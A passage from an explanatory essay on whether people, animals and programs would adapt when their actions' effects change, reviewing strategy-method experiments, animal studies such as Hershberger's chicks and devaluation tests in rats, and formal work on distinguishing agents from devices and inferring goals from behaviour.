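Later work has not settled the direction of the error. In *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II*, Chen and Schonger studied the *ultimatum game*, in which one person proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. In an online experiment with 78 responders, those who saw the actual offer accepted it 92 per cent of the time, about 20 percentage points more often than those who answered in advance. Rejecting an offer punishes the proposer, so those who answered in advance punished more, the opposite of what Brandts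 and Charness reported. In a laboratory experiment the gap was 18 points, and it grew to 27 when the instructions called the players "dictator" and "subject".

Chen and Schonger argue that the two methods can present people with different games even when the money at stake is the same. Some people may feel humiliated by agreeing in advance to accept a poor offer, even if nobody ever makes one. With direct response, they decide whether to accept a poor offer only if they receive one.

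A player also expects to lose little by making a promise about an unlikely event. If the entrant has a 1 per cent chance of opening a shop, an incumbent who commits to fighting gives up only 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 on average. In *Strategy vs. Direct Response Method*, a plan for an experiment, Chen and Roel (2019) suggested that selfish people might use such promises to appear principled, to themselves or to others.

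The largest test so far gives the strategy method more support. *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026) had over 8,000 online participants play an ultimatum game and a prisoner's dilemma with two options at each move. Answering in advance did not appear to change how often people rewarded cooperation or rejected unfair offers. It did make them less likely to reward defection or reject fair offers, which the paper interprets as fewer mistakes. The result makes a general bias in simple games less likely, but it does not show that people can predict their own anger, because the instructions were neutral.

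The way a question is asked can change people's answers even when nobody is angry. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, had each participant play six centipede games in three ways. In direct response, participants made a choice only when they reached a turn. In the full strategy method, they stated in advance what they would do at every turn, including turns after the point where they planned to stop. In the *reduced* strategy method, they stated only when they would stop. Standard game theory predicts the same behaviour in all three, but people stopped later under the reduced method.

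Hu and colleagues trace this to the number of options. Suppose a player has two turns and chooses at random. If the player decides turn by turn, they stop at the first turn half the time. A random choice among the four complete strategies gives the same result, because two of them begin with stopping. The reduced method offers three options (stop at the first turn, stop at the second, or never stop), so the player stops at the first turn only a third of the time. More sophisticated players who expect some opponents to choose at random then have a reason to pass for longer. As this account predicts, results from the full strategy method and direct response did not differ significantly in five of the six games.

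The strategy method can therefore show what a player would do at points that ordinary play doesn't reach, though using it may change the answer. Even a perfect answer lists the player's responses for only one set of payoffs. An experimenter would still need a changed-effect test, which asks for the incumbent's strategy again after changing the effects of a price war.

### Are preferences dispositions to choose?

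The argument against the incumbent's threat relied on the incumbent preferring 1 to −1. On one view, that preference is a disposition to choose. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) describes the core of *revealed preference theory* as the view that preferences are just patterns in choice behaviour. If those patterns include hypothetical choices, an incumbent that has never faced a rival can still prefer accommodating to fighting, because it would accommodate if a rival came.

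Defining preferences as dispositions to choose lets an experimenter test them. But if the incumbent's preference is just its disposition to accommodate, we can't also use the preference as independent evidence of that disposition. The incumbent's choices in other situations may not help much, because someone who would rather receive a dollar than lose one might still pay a dollar to hurt a rival. The payoffs in the table have to include the satisfaction of hurting the rival, and we may not know how large that is until we know what the incumbent would do.

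In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. Hausman thinks they have confused the reasonable demand that theories be testable with a demand to avoid all mention of subjective states. Choices reveal preferences only given the chooser's beliefs, and this is especially clear in games.

Suppose two entrants stay out. One wants money and expects a price war. The other expects no price war but would rather not take customers from the incumbent, an old friend. Many other combinations of belief and goal would also fit the choice to stay out. If both entrants received a convincing promise that there would be no price war, only the first would open a shop.

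A defender of revealed preference could try to measure beliefs by choices too, for example by offering the entrants a bet on whether the incumbent would fight. We can infer their beliefs from their bets only if we assume they want to win. The bet also never pays out if nobody opens a shop, unless the incumbent has already committed to a response under the strategy method.

In a *public goods game*, people decide how much to give to a common fund that benefits the whole group. Marino Fages used the strategy method to find out how much people would give in response to different contributions by others, and combined their answers with what they expected others to give. Together, these predicted how much people cooperated in every version of the game. After the analysis accounted for people's willingness to respond to one another, most of the remaining difference in cooperation between versions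 came from what they expected others to do.

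## How have experimenters tested whether animals would adapt?

Animals cannot write down a strategy in advance, so experimenters have to change the effects of their actions and watch what happens.

### Chicks through the looking-glass

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, describes a runway where hungry chicks could reach a food cup only by walking away from it, as Alice must do to approach things in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*. Photocells tracked the chick's shadow, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick but twice as far. A chick that started 10 cm from the cup and walked 10 cm toward it ended up 20 cm away. If it walked 10 cm in the opposite direction, the cup followed it for 20 cm and reached it.

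For a second set of chicks, the cup moved only half as far as the chick. These chicks could still reach the food by walking toward it, but they had to walk twice the usual distance. In each set, half the chicks saw only the cup move. The others stood inside a long bottomless box with the cup fixed to its wall, so everything they could see moved with the cup.

Hershberger used 40 chicks, ten in each group. They were four days old when training began and had lived in small cages that were dark for 55 minutes of every hour, so they had little experience of walking toward anything. Hershberger gave each chick 25 training trials, placing it right beside a stationary cup so that it learned to eat there. Testing then took ten days, with ten trials a day of up to a minute each. The chicks started 7.6 cm from the cup and moved farther away only after four successes in a row. At the end, each chick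 had ten more trials with nothing moving.

| What moved | How far it moved, compared with the chick | Test trials in which the chick reached the food | Final trials, with nothing moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and surroundings | Twice as far | 22% | 97% |
| Cup alone | Twice as far | 35% | 100% |
| Cup and surroundings | Half as far | 94% | 96% |
| Cup alone | Half as far | 99% | 100% |

The final trials show that the unsuccessful chicks could walk, wanted the food and recognised the cup, so they failed because of the reversal. The other two groups could succeed without adapting, because their old policy, "walk toward the cup until you reach it", also works when the cup retreats at half speed.

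One chick in the reversed surroundings did learn to get the food. It stood sideways with its head up and stepped to the left until a piece of glitter tape on the wall above the cup was straight ahead. Then it lowered its head and ate. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. Hershberger argues that this chick had found a way to ignore the reversal rather than overcome it, because whenever it lowered its head too early, it chased the cup away like the others. That seems right about how the chick got the food, but the chick still meets the would-adapt definition, which requires only that the policy change to suit the new effects.

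The other chicks may have needed more time. On average, each chick spent less than an hour and a half in total in the reversed surroundings, spread over ten days. Between sessions it returned to a cage where food stayed in place when the chick walked toward it. Hershberger acknowledges that an animal might eventually reorganise itself to cope with a reversal if it survived long enough.

### What an animal keeps steady

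The experiment tested William Powers's theory that animals compare what they perceive with what they intend to perceive, and act to reduce the difference. Reversing the effect of each correction should make such an animal run away from its goal, like the torpedo with crossed steering cables. Powers also devised the *test for the controlled variable*, a procedure for finding out which quantity a person or animal is trying to hold steady. The tester guesses a quantity, works out how far a disturbance would move it if the person or animal did not resist, applies the disturbance, and checks whether the quantity moves much less than that.

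Suppose a woman is using a joystick to keep a dot on a mark in the middle of a screen, and a computer pushes the dot 10 mm to the right. The dot's position is the push plus the stick's position, so if she did nothing the dot would stay 10 mm from the mark. If she moves the stick at each step to cancel 80 per cent of the remaining error, the dot's distance from the mark falls from 10 mm to 2 mm, then 0.4 mm, then 0.08 mm, while the stick ends up almost 10 mm to the left. The tester can conclude that she is controlling the position of the dot, not the stick.

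She might be keeping the dot on the mark or in the middle of the screen. To find out, the tester moves the mark and sees whether the dot follows. The tester should also hide the dot from her. If it still stays steady, something other than her watching it is holding it in place. This step rules out cases like the marble in a bowl, which returns to the bottom without perceiving anything.

This careful disturbance test can show what a system's behaviour is for, which watching the stick cannot. But Hershberger's chicks would presumably have passed it. If someone had slid the cup 5 cm down the runway and left it there, the chicks would have walked the extra 5 cm. They failed only when walking toward the cup took them farther from it.

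### The digger wasp

The best-known story about an animal that fails to adapt concerns the digger wasp *Sphex*. The female stocks her burrow with paralysed crickets for her young. She drags a cricket to the entrance, leaves it there while she goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls it inside. In the nineteenth century, the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away while a wasp was inside. She dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect the burrow again. Fabre repeated this forty times, and she never pulled the cricket straight in. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, using it to show how mindless apparently clever behaviour can be.

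The philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story's history in *The Sphex Story* (2013) and found that the evidence had always been mixed. Fabre himself later repeated the experiment at another colony, where the wasps inspected the burrow again two or three times and then dragged the cricket straight in. Later studies did not find that endless repetition was the norm either. Keijzer adds that the repetition can be part of adaptive behaviour. Inspecting the burrow again takes a wasp little effort, and in nature her cricket would not be moved forty times.

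It is also unclear which kind of test Fabre performed. Moving the cricket once is a disturbance, which the wasp corrects by bringing it back. Moving it every time she goes inside changes the result of leaving a cricket at the entrance. The wasps in the second colony changed their policy in response, but the famous wasp did not. Someone who read only the first half of Fabre's report would therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the species.

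People can also use anecdotes like this to argue that an animal does have intentions. Heyes (1987), in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, discusses the caddis-fly larva, which builds a case from pieces of leaf in a staggered arrangement. If someone cuts the front off the case, leaving a smooth edge, the larva restores the staggered pattern by clipping new pieces in shapes it did not use the first time. The zoologist Donald Griffin took this flexibility as a sign of intention. Heyes objected that neither Griffin nor Dennett had given biologists adequate guidelines for deciding which behaviour does *not* deserve such a description. People readily see intentions even in films of moving triangles and circles, so the fact that such a description seems natural is poor evidence of intention.

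### A belief and a desire

Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed such guidelines in 1990. They held that scientists should explain an animal's action by its intentions only if experiments show that the action depends on both a belief that it causes a certain outcome and a desire for that outcome. The belief and desire must also combine rationally. For example, a rat that believes pressing a lever brings sugar, and wants sugar, should press the lever. It should stop pressing if it loses either the belief or the desire.

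Each half of the standard has its own test. To test for the belief, the experimenter changes what the action does. Suppose that in any given second a rat has a 5 per cent chance of getting food if it presses the lever and no chance if it doesn't. The difference, 0.05, measures how much pressing helps.

An experimenter can reduce this difference to zero by also giving the rat a 5 per cent chance of food in the seconds when it does not press. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes how the animal typically responds by pressing less. The rat has only a weak reason to change, though, because continuing to press takes effort but does not reduce the food it gets. If it kept pressing, that would not be strong evidence that it could not adapt, as with the informed mouse when its best choice stays the same.

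An *omission schedule* gives the rat a better reason to stop pressing. Food arrives only if the rat doesn't press, so the difference becomes 0 − 0.05 = −0.05, and the rat loses a chance of food with every press. Hershberger's reversed runway resembles an omission schedule for walking toward the cup, and both are changed-effect tests.

To test for the desire, experimenters make the outcome less attractive without changing the action's effect, which psychologists call *outcome devaluation*. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported two such experiments with hungry rats. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes the method. Each rat pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet, either sugar or grain, and received the other kind for free. The experimenters then took the lever away and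 made the rat ill after it ate one kind of pellet, repeating this until it refused that kind altogether.

When the experimenters returned the lever, pressing it delivered no pellets. The rats pressed less if they had come to dislike the pellets they used to earn than if they had come to dislike the free ones. Both groups had been equally ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. The rats also could not have learned during the test that pressing produced a pellet they disliked, because it produced nothing. They must have remembered which pellet the lever used to deliver and combined that memory with their new dislike of it.

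The two tests do not always give the same result. In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley compares how rats approach the place where food arrives with how they press a lever for it.

| Rat's behaviour | If it no longer brings food | If the food loses its appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching the place where food arrives | Continues, even if approaching cancels the food | Declines at once |
| Pressing a lever | Declines | Declines only after the rat has tried the food again |

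The rat's approach to the food looks sensible if one checks only whether the rat still wants the food. The first column shows that the rat is not approaching *in order to* get it. A would-adapt definition needs that column too, because devaluation changes what the animal wants but not the effects of its actions. In MacDermott and colleagues' terms, devaluation tests whether a system is retargetable, and the omission schedule tests whether it is robust.

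*Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* ran both kinds of test on the same rats, which had learned to press a lever and to push a tilting device. The researchers devalued an outcome and gave the rats a choice between the two actions, again without any rewards. After retraining the rats, they weakened the link between one action and its outcome and offered the choice again. The choice is useful because a tired or unwell rat should do less of both actions, while a rat using what it knows should shift from one to the other.

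### The pigeon that kept coming back

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected to the 1990 standard. According to Heyes and Dickinson's *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), Allen and Bekoff argued that nobody can test a hypothesis about an animal's mind in isolation, because one can always save it by changing some other assumption. They also thought the proposed tests took too little account of the animals' evolutionary history and natural surroundings.

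Heyes and Dickinson had argued that if an animal keeps approaching food on an omission schedule, this is evidence that it does not believe that approaching brings food. Allen and Bekoff also objected that Hershberger's chicks did reach the cup on roughly 30 per cent of trials, which they suggested might be often enough to sustain the belief.

Heyes and Dickinson replied with evidence from pigeons. Pigeons will peck at a light that comes on just before food arrives, even though they don't have to. In the original experiment, 68 of 70 birds did so within 160 trials, according to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*. Other experimenters then made any peck at the light cancel the food. Most of the birds kept pecking and missed many rewards. Only one collected more than 90 per cent of them, according to *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*,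 which presents a computer model of this behaviour. The model's simulated birds lose almost half of the 50 rewards available in each session under one group of settings, and behave like the successful bird under another.

Heyes and Dickinson's pigeon pecked steadily when the omission schedule began, so it received no food. The light then stopped signaling food, and the bird lost interest in it. Once the bird stopped pecking, food again followed the light, the light became attractive, and the bird resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

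A simple rule can produce such a cycle. Let s be the strength of the light as a signal for food, between 0 and 1, and suppose the bird pecks whenever s is above 0.5. After a trial with food, s moves halfway toward 1, and after a trial without food, it halves. If s starts at 0.8, the bird pecks and gets no food, so s falls to 0.4. On the next trial the bird does not peck and gets food, so s rises to 0.7 and it pecks again. It will keep alternating forever and collect half the food. Its behaviour changes from trial to trial, but it follows the same policy throughout, and that policy does not suit the new effects of pecking.

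The cycle is hard to reconcile with Allen and Bekoff's suggestion. If the bird pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food whenever it held back should have weakened the belief. Instead, those experiences restored the pecking. Heyes and Dickinson call this irrational, and their argument is persuasive in the pigeon's case.

The evidence about the chicks is less conclusive. When only the cup moved, each chick first got better at reaching the food and then got worse, as one would expect if success restored the urge to approach. Hershberger has a different explanation. In that version of the runway, a piece of tape on the wall marked the spot where chick and cup would meet, and the chicks learned to walk to the tape and then turn to eat. With practice, they began turning too early, and the cup shot away. Some began to walk off as if unconcerned, peck at the wall, and then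 turn suddenly and lunge at the cup. Hershberger suggests that the chicks had two competing goals, the tape and the cup. The chicks that lunged had at least changed their tactics, even if the new ones worked no better.

Heyes and Dickinson accept the general objection that no single experiment is decisive, and say their criteria have practical value rather than logical force. They worry that appeals to evolution can protect a favoured explanation from ever being proved wrong. If evolution has suited an animal's behaviour to its usual surroundings, that behaviour will look rational there whether or not the animal reasons. Experimenters therefore have to put the animal in a situation where the usual connections no longer hold.

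Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, takes a different view of when scientists should settle what they are testing for. Allen compares minds with gold. Early chemists identified gold by its colour, hardness and density, but it would have been a mistake to define it by those properties before comparing many samples and learning about atoms. Allen thinks researchers should likewise start with a philosophical account of mental states and be ready to revise it after comparing different species. This is sound advice about a word like "intention", whose meaning is open to revision. It is a weaker objection to a changed-effect test, because researchers can observe whether a pigeon stops pecking when pecking makes it lose food, whatever they later decide to call that behaviour.

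### Thirsty rats and false negatives

Heyes and Dickinson give an example in which their own method could easily mislead. Suppose rats learn, while hungry, to press a lever for sugar solution. An experimenter then makes them thirsty instead, reasonably assuming that this will change how much they want the solution, but they keep pressing at the same rate. The experimenter might naturally infer that the rats were not pressing to get the solution.

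That inference would be wrong. Dickinson and G. R. Dawson found in the late 1980s that rats adjust their pressing when they go from hungry to thirsty, but only if they have previously been given both sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. Until a rat has drunk sugar solution while thirsty, it apparently does not know what the solution is worth in that state, so making it thirsty changes what it needs without changing what it wants. Lever pressing lags behind approach in Hurley's comparison for a similar reason, because after an illness a rat may need to taste a food again before its dislike affects what it does to earn that food.

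The same gap can appear in a changed-effect test if a rat has not found out that pressing the lever now cancels food. Before counting a failure as evidence that an animal would not adapt, an experimenter has to check that it had enough experience of the change to learn about it and was physically able to respond. In Hershberger's experiment, the chick that sidestepped showed that a chick was physically able to get the food, but it is less clear that the chicks had enough experience to learn about the change.

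Heyes and Dickinson also warn against too much caution. One can always suppose that an animal needed one more day or one more taste, and if no result could count against a claim of intention, people could make the claim about a sunflower that turns toward the light. The result with the thirsty rats was a real false negative because experimenters could supply the missing experience, and the outcome changed when they did.

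### Habits and the training that produces them

An animal can also fail to adapt because of how it learned the action. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) describes a man who set out to fetch his car but stopped on the back porch to put on his boots and gardening jacket. He could act for a purpose, but the porch had set off a routine. Psychologists call an action a *habit* when the situation triggers it regardless of what it will achieve.

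In 1980, the year before the successful experiments with the two kinds of pellet, Adams found no sign that rats took account of an outcome's value. In the procedure Nelson describes, the rats trained for five days, mostly on a schedule that made a sugar pellet available about once a minute. They then learned to avoid the pellets, which made them ill. When the lever delivered nothing, these rats pressed it as often as rats with no aversion. But once pressing produced pellets again, they pressed less than the others.

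By the usual standard, these rats were acting out of habit, yet they changed their behaviour when they met the unwanted pellets again. The devaluation test, run without rewards, measures whether a rat can work out what to do from what it already knows. A would-adapt definition also allows the rat to learn from new results as they come in. A rat can therefore fail the stricter devaluation test and still have the would-adapt disposition, so "habitual" does not mean "unable to adapt".

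Perez and Dickinson trace the difference between the 1980 and 1981 results to the schedule of rewards. On an *interval* schedule, which Adams used in 1980, food becomes available after some time, and the next press collects it. On a *ratio* schedule, used in 1981, every press has the same chance of producing food. If B is the number of presses a minute, a ratio schedule gives nB rewards a minute, where n is the chance that a press produces food. One common formula for the reward rate on an interval schedule is B/(tB + a), where t is the average wait and a depends on the experiment.

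With t = 1 minute, a = 1 and n = 1/11, a rat that presses 10 times a minute earns about 0.91 rewards a minute on either schedule. If it doubles its pressing to 20, the ratio schedule doubles its rewards to 1.82, but the interval schedule raises them only to 0.95. A rat on the interval schedule could vary its pressing a good deal and hardly notice any effect on how much food it gets.

In later experiments, Dickinson and colleagues paired rats so that each press had the same chance of reward on both schedules, and in another comparison they matched the rewards per minute. In both comparisons, only the rats with ratio training pressed less after the outcome lost its value. Perez and Dickinson conclude that animals learn what an action does from how closely its rate correlates with the rate of reward. Similarly, in an experiment by Phil Reed, people judged that pressing a key had more influence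 on the outcome of a fictional investment when the rewards came on a ratio schedule.

The rats on the interval schedule learn little about what would happen if they did something else. Giving them two levers with different rewards helps. Rats that chose between a lever for grain pellets and a lever for sugar solution, both on interval schedules, later responded to devaluation, even when the test included only one lever. Rats that had earned only one of the rewards and received the other for free did not.

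Because so much depends on training, a result applies to a particular action with a particular history, not to the rat in general. Ability may also depend on the setting. Hurley raises the possibility that a monkey could work out that A outranks C if A outranks B and B outranks C, yet be unable to use the same reasoning to tell which of three trees has the most fruit. She calls such limited areas of competence "islands of practical rationality". An animal could likewise have the would-adapt disposition in one setting and lack it in another, so a chick that cannot cope with a retreating food cup might cope well with some other reversal.

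*Hierarchical Action Control* points out that it is also hard to establish that a behaviour is a habit. The evidence is usually that a rat did not respond, which could have happened for any of the reasons above. In Nelson's experiments, rats with long training normally ignored the value of the outcome, but they became sensitive to it again when Nelson changed the reward schedule or the size of the reward. Changing what an action brings about may therefore turn a habit back into a goal-directed action. In a devaluation test, such a change is something like a fink, because it supplies the sensitivity that the experimenter is looking for. A would-adapt definition can count the same recovery towards the rat being an agent, provided that whatever restores the sensitivity was already inside the rat.

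## Can behaviour alone tell an agent from a device?

An observer often has only a record of what a system did, and can't intervene as an experimenter does by changing what a rat's lever does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a way to calculate from such a record how likely it is that the system is an agent. The paper describes a *device* by its input-output rule, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right", and an agent by the goal it optimises, such as reaching a balloon. It then compares the two kinds of description using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

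### Weighing a rule against a goal

Let D be the probability that the system would have acted as it did if it were a device, and G the probability that it would have done so if it were an agent. Orseau and colleagues start by treating the two possibilities as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (D + G).

D is an average over many possible rules. G is an average over possible goals and over how often an agent with each goal makes mistakes.

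In the test world, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device description, the triangle responds only to its last move and to whatever is in the cell in front of it. Under the agent description, it wants one of the balloons and usually takes a shortest path there. In one run, the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The agent description made these moves about 940 times as probable as the device description did (the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities were 11.31 and 18.16), and the probability that the triangle was an agent came to about 0.999. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the evidence favoured the device description even more strongly.

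In a smaller example, a mouse sees cheese on the left in five runs and on the right in five others, and always goes to it. Under the device description, these are two separate situations, and the mouse might have any tendency to go left or right in each. If all tendencies are equally likely beforehand, the chance that it goes to the cheese all five times is 1/6 in each situation, so the probability of all ten choices is D = 1/36. Under the agent description, a single error rate covers all ten runs. If all error rates are equally likely beforehand, the probability of the same choices is G = 1/11. The probability that the mouse is an agent is then 36/47, or about 0.77. The agent description does better because one goal covers both situations, much as Bennett required a goal to unify behaviour that physiology does not.

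Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. One is that the method cannot tell an agent from a device in very simple settings, where the policy is so short that no goal could describe it more briefly. If the cheese is always on the right, the mouse faces only one situation, and ten choices of "right" give D = G = 1/11. After a thousand runs both are 1/1001, and the probability that the mouse is an agent is still one half. A changed-effect test could show which the mouse is, because even a policy this simple can change when the cheese moves.

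They also object that the method considers only what the system actually did, and they illustrate this with the rock in the pipe. If the triangle had replayed a fixed list of moves, it would have left the same record and received the same 0.999, but if someone had moved the balloon, the triangle would have missed it.

The two definitions also disagree about deliberately built systems. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, which can choose good moves without searching ahead. A full description of the network is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is short, so they think there is a strong case for describing it as an agent. But the finished network would keep playing the same way if the rules of go changed, so it is not an agent by the would-adapt definition.

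The verdict can also depend on which kinds of agent the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. When the calculation allowed only agents that keep the same goal, the agent description scored 92.14 against the device's 64.49, so the triangle looked like a device. When it also allowed agents that occasionally switch goals, the agent description scored 30.30, well below the device's score, so the triangle looked like an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence, since they call the probability subjective and say that every physical system can be described as an agent or as a device.

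### A goal for every fixed rule

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine a theorist with the most complete record of a robot's behaviour, who knows how it would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, over any number of trials. This theorist could tell at once whether the robot was replaying a fixed list of moves. The question is whether the theorist could also tell, from behaviour alone, if the robot is an agent.

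Their answer depends on a theorem from their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). A policy is *deterministic* if the same history always leads to the same action. According to the theorem, every deterministic policy is the unique best policy for some environment and goal. The goal is always to make some success event happen at least once, and the system need not be able to observe whether it has happened.

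One can construct such a combination for any deterministic policy. Let success occur with probability 1/2 at each step until the system first departs from the policy, and never after that. McGregor and colleagues use 3/4, but any probability strictly between 0 and 1 works. If the system always follows the policy, the probability of n steps without success is (1/2)^n, which shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the system eventually succeeds with probability 1. If it departs after n chances, it succeeds with probability 1 − (1/2)^n, which is about 0.999 for ten chances and less than 1 for any finite number.

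A rival policy might differ only in rare circumstances, so the environment in the construction picks the system's inputs at random, giving every sequence of inputs some chance of occurring. Suppose each input is "light" or "dark" with equal probability, and a rival policy departs at its second action only if the first input was "dark". The rival policy succeeds with probability 3/4 in half the cases and with probability 1 in the other half, or 7/8 overall. The chance of success at each step must also be less than 1, because if the system were certain to have succeeded already, its later actions would not matter and other policies would be just as good.

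If all policies are available, a policy that involves chance can never be uniquely best in this way. Its success rate is an average of the success rates of several other policies, at least one of which must do as well as the average. But a policy that involves chance can be uniquely best when memory is limited. McGregor and colleagues describe a driver who wants to leave a motorway at the second exit but can never remember whether they have already passed an exit. Always turning off means leaving too early, and never turning off means not leaving at all. Turning off with probability p at each exit succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is greatest, at 1/4, when p = 1/2, so tossing a coin at each exit is uniquely best among the policies open to a driver with no memory.

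If "agent" means anything that behaves as the best policy for some goal in some environment would, then every deterministic system is an agent, and no observation of its behaviour could show otherwise. McGregor and colleagues say this is, in a sense, a "no-go theorem". It generalises Dennett's joke that one can always say a lectern stays still because it believes any movement would ruin its only hope of success. More data would not help, because the result holds even for a theorist who knows every response the system would give.

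Much of the freedom comes from varying the environment together with the goal. The lectern's supposed environment is nothing like a real lecture room, because it is only what the theorist takes the lectern to believe. Fixing the environment would not remove the problem, because if a goal can concern the system's own actions, the goal "perform exactly these actions" fits any deterministic policy in any environment.

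The theorist's complete list of responses would still distinguish a mouse from a lectern. In this framework, a policy maps the whole history of inputs and actions to the next action, so whatever a mouse learns is already part of its policy. The list would show the mouse switching to the left after enough runs with the cheese there, and the lectern staying put whatever happened. But the list does not settle whether a change in behaviour suits a goal. Although the pigeon that kept returning to the light lost a lot of food, its pecking would be ideal in a world where success depended on pecking in exactly that pattern. A would-adapt definition therefore has to restrict what may count as a goal. Kenton and colleagues do this by having someone choose the variables before the experiment begins, and any utility must be one of them.

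### The cost of a contrived goal

The theorem is less of a problem for the comparison between agents and devices, because Orseau and colleagues do more than check whether some goal fits. In the grid, they allowed only four goals, and none of them was "move exactly like this". In a more general version, they give each rule or goal a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its description in bits, so one with a longer description needs better evidence.

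Suppose it takes 100 bits to state a system's input-output rule. The contrived goal, "follow this rule or lose your chance", has to include the rule, so it might take 110 bits. It makes the same predictions as the rule but gets only 2^(−10), or about a thousandth, of the rule's weight. If the system instead plays a game whose aim takes 40 bits to state and predicts its moves equally well, that goal gets 2^60 times the rule's weight. A goal therefore gets more weight than the rule only if it describes the behaviour in fewer bits, which a contrived goal never does.

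This works only if the observer chooses the penalty well. Orseau and colleagues point out that the possible device programs include some that contain a goal and compute how to pursue it. If the code for this computation takes 50 bits, a device description of the game-player needs at most 90 bits, and the goal's advantage shrinks from 2^60 to 2^50. They suggest penalising devices for their computation time. But then nearly everything might look like an agent, because agent descriptions are not penalised for calculating the best action. To compensate, they suggest counting the length of each goal twice. These adjustments are reasonable, but an observer cannot tell from a record of the system's behaviour how large they should be.

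McGregor and colleagues doubt that the method can separate agents from non-agents in principle. Their own framework, by contrast, allows every attribution that fits, including silly ones, and has no way to rank them. They suspect that considering limits on memory and other resources may help rank them. Another possible standard is usefulness to an observer.

### Which goal does it have?

Even when everyone agrees that a system has goals, it is hard to identify them. Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* try to infer an agent's reward function, which specifies how much it values each outcome, from its behaviour. The simplest obstacle is that a reward of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour, because it makes all policies equally good. Requiring the observed policy to be better than all others excludes this answer. The theorem on deterministic policies still holds under that requirement,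 so excluding zero reward does not solve the problem it raises.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, review some other ambiguities. A mouse has the same best policy whether it values cheese at 1 or 2, but this ambiguity is harmless because its preferences are the same too. More serious ambiguities disappear if researchers observe the best policies in enough different environments. For example, a mouse that always goes right, where the cheese is, might want the cheese or the right-hand square, and moving the cheese would show which.

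That reasoning assumes the mouse always chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption and explain a policy as a reward plus a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the agent's biases. Any reward then fits any policy, given a suitable planner. There are at least four explanations for why a mouse goes to the cheese.

| What the mouse wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
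| Cheese | It picks the best action |
| To avoid cheese | It picks the worst action |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed rule whatever it wants |
| To perform exactly the actions it performs | It picks the best action |

All four explanations predict the same behaviour in every environment, so a changed-effect test cannot distinguish them. If the cheese moves and the mouse follows it, for example, each explanation accounts for the change.

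Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation fails to pick out the right one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy. The explanation that the mouse wants nothing consists of little more than the policy, so it is about as simple as possible. A realistic account of a person, with preferences and biases described separately, contains more information and needs a longer program. "Wants to avoid cheese and picks the worst action" is barely longer than "wants cheese and picks the best", because it only reverses the signs of both the reward and the planner. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right explanation is short.

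This is compatible with the case for penalising contrived goals. "Wants nothing and follows a fixed rule" is a device description. A goal-based description can beat it in the comparison by Orseau and colleagues because they specify the planner in advance. They assume that agents choose the best action except for random errors, so the description doesn't have to include any biases. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour does not justify any such choice of planner. They call the choice a *normative assumption*, and think people must share many of these assumptions, since we often agree about when someone is being irrational.

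Even with a fixed planner, opposite goals may explain the same behaviour. Orseau and colleagues assume beforehand that an error rate of 100 per cent is as likely as a rate of zero. When there are only two actions, an agent that always errs is perfectly predictable. In the example with ten runs, a mouse that hates cheese and always errs therefore has the same probability, 1/11, as a mouse that loves cheese and never errs. To rule out the first explanation, an observer has to assume that agents usually get things right.

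Even if the observer grants that a system acts on a model of the world, its past behaviour supports only limited predictions about what it will do in new environments. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on such a system's behaviour in environments where the observer has never seen it. They describe these bounds as a theoretical limit on prediction from behavioural data alone.

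### Scoring by degree

Some researchers ask how goal-directed a system is instead of whether it is an agent. MacDermott and colleagues do this with the measure that gave 0.19 for a mouse going to visible cheese 80 per cent of the time. For each level of success, they consider the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume only the system's goal and competence. They call the measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness* because entropy measures randomness. For a single choice, the most random policy picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's expected utility and β is how strongly the choice depends on utility.

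Suppose getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. With β = ln 2, the policy goes to the cheese with probability 2/(2 + 1/2) = 0.8, just as the mouse does. The average log probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19.

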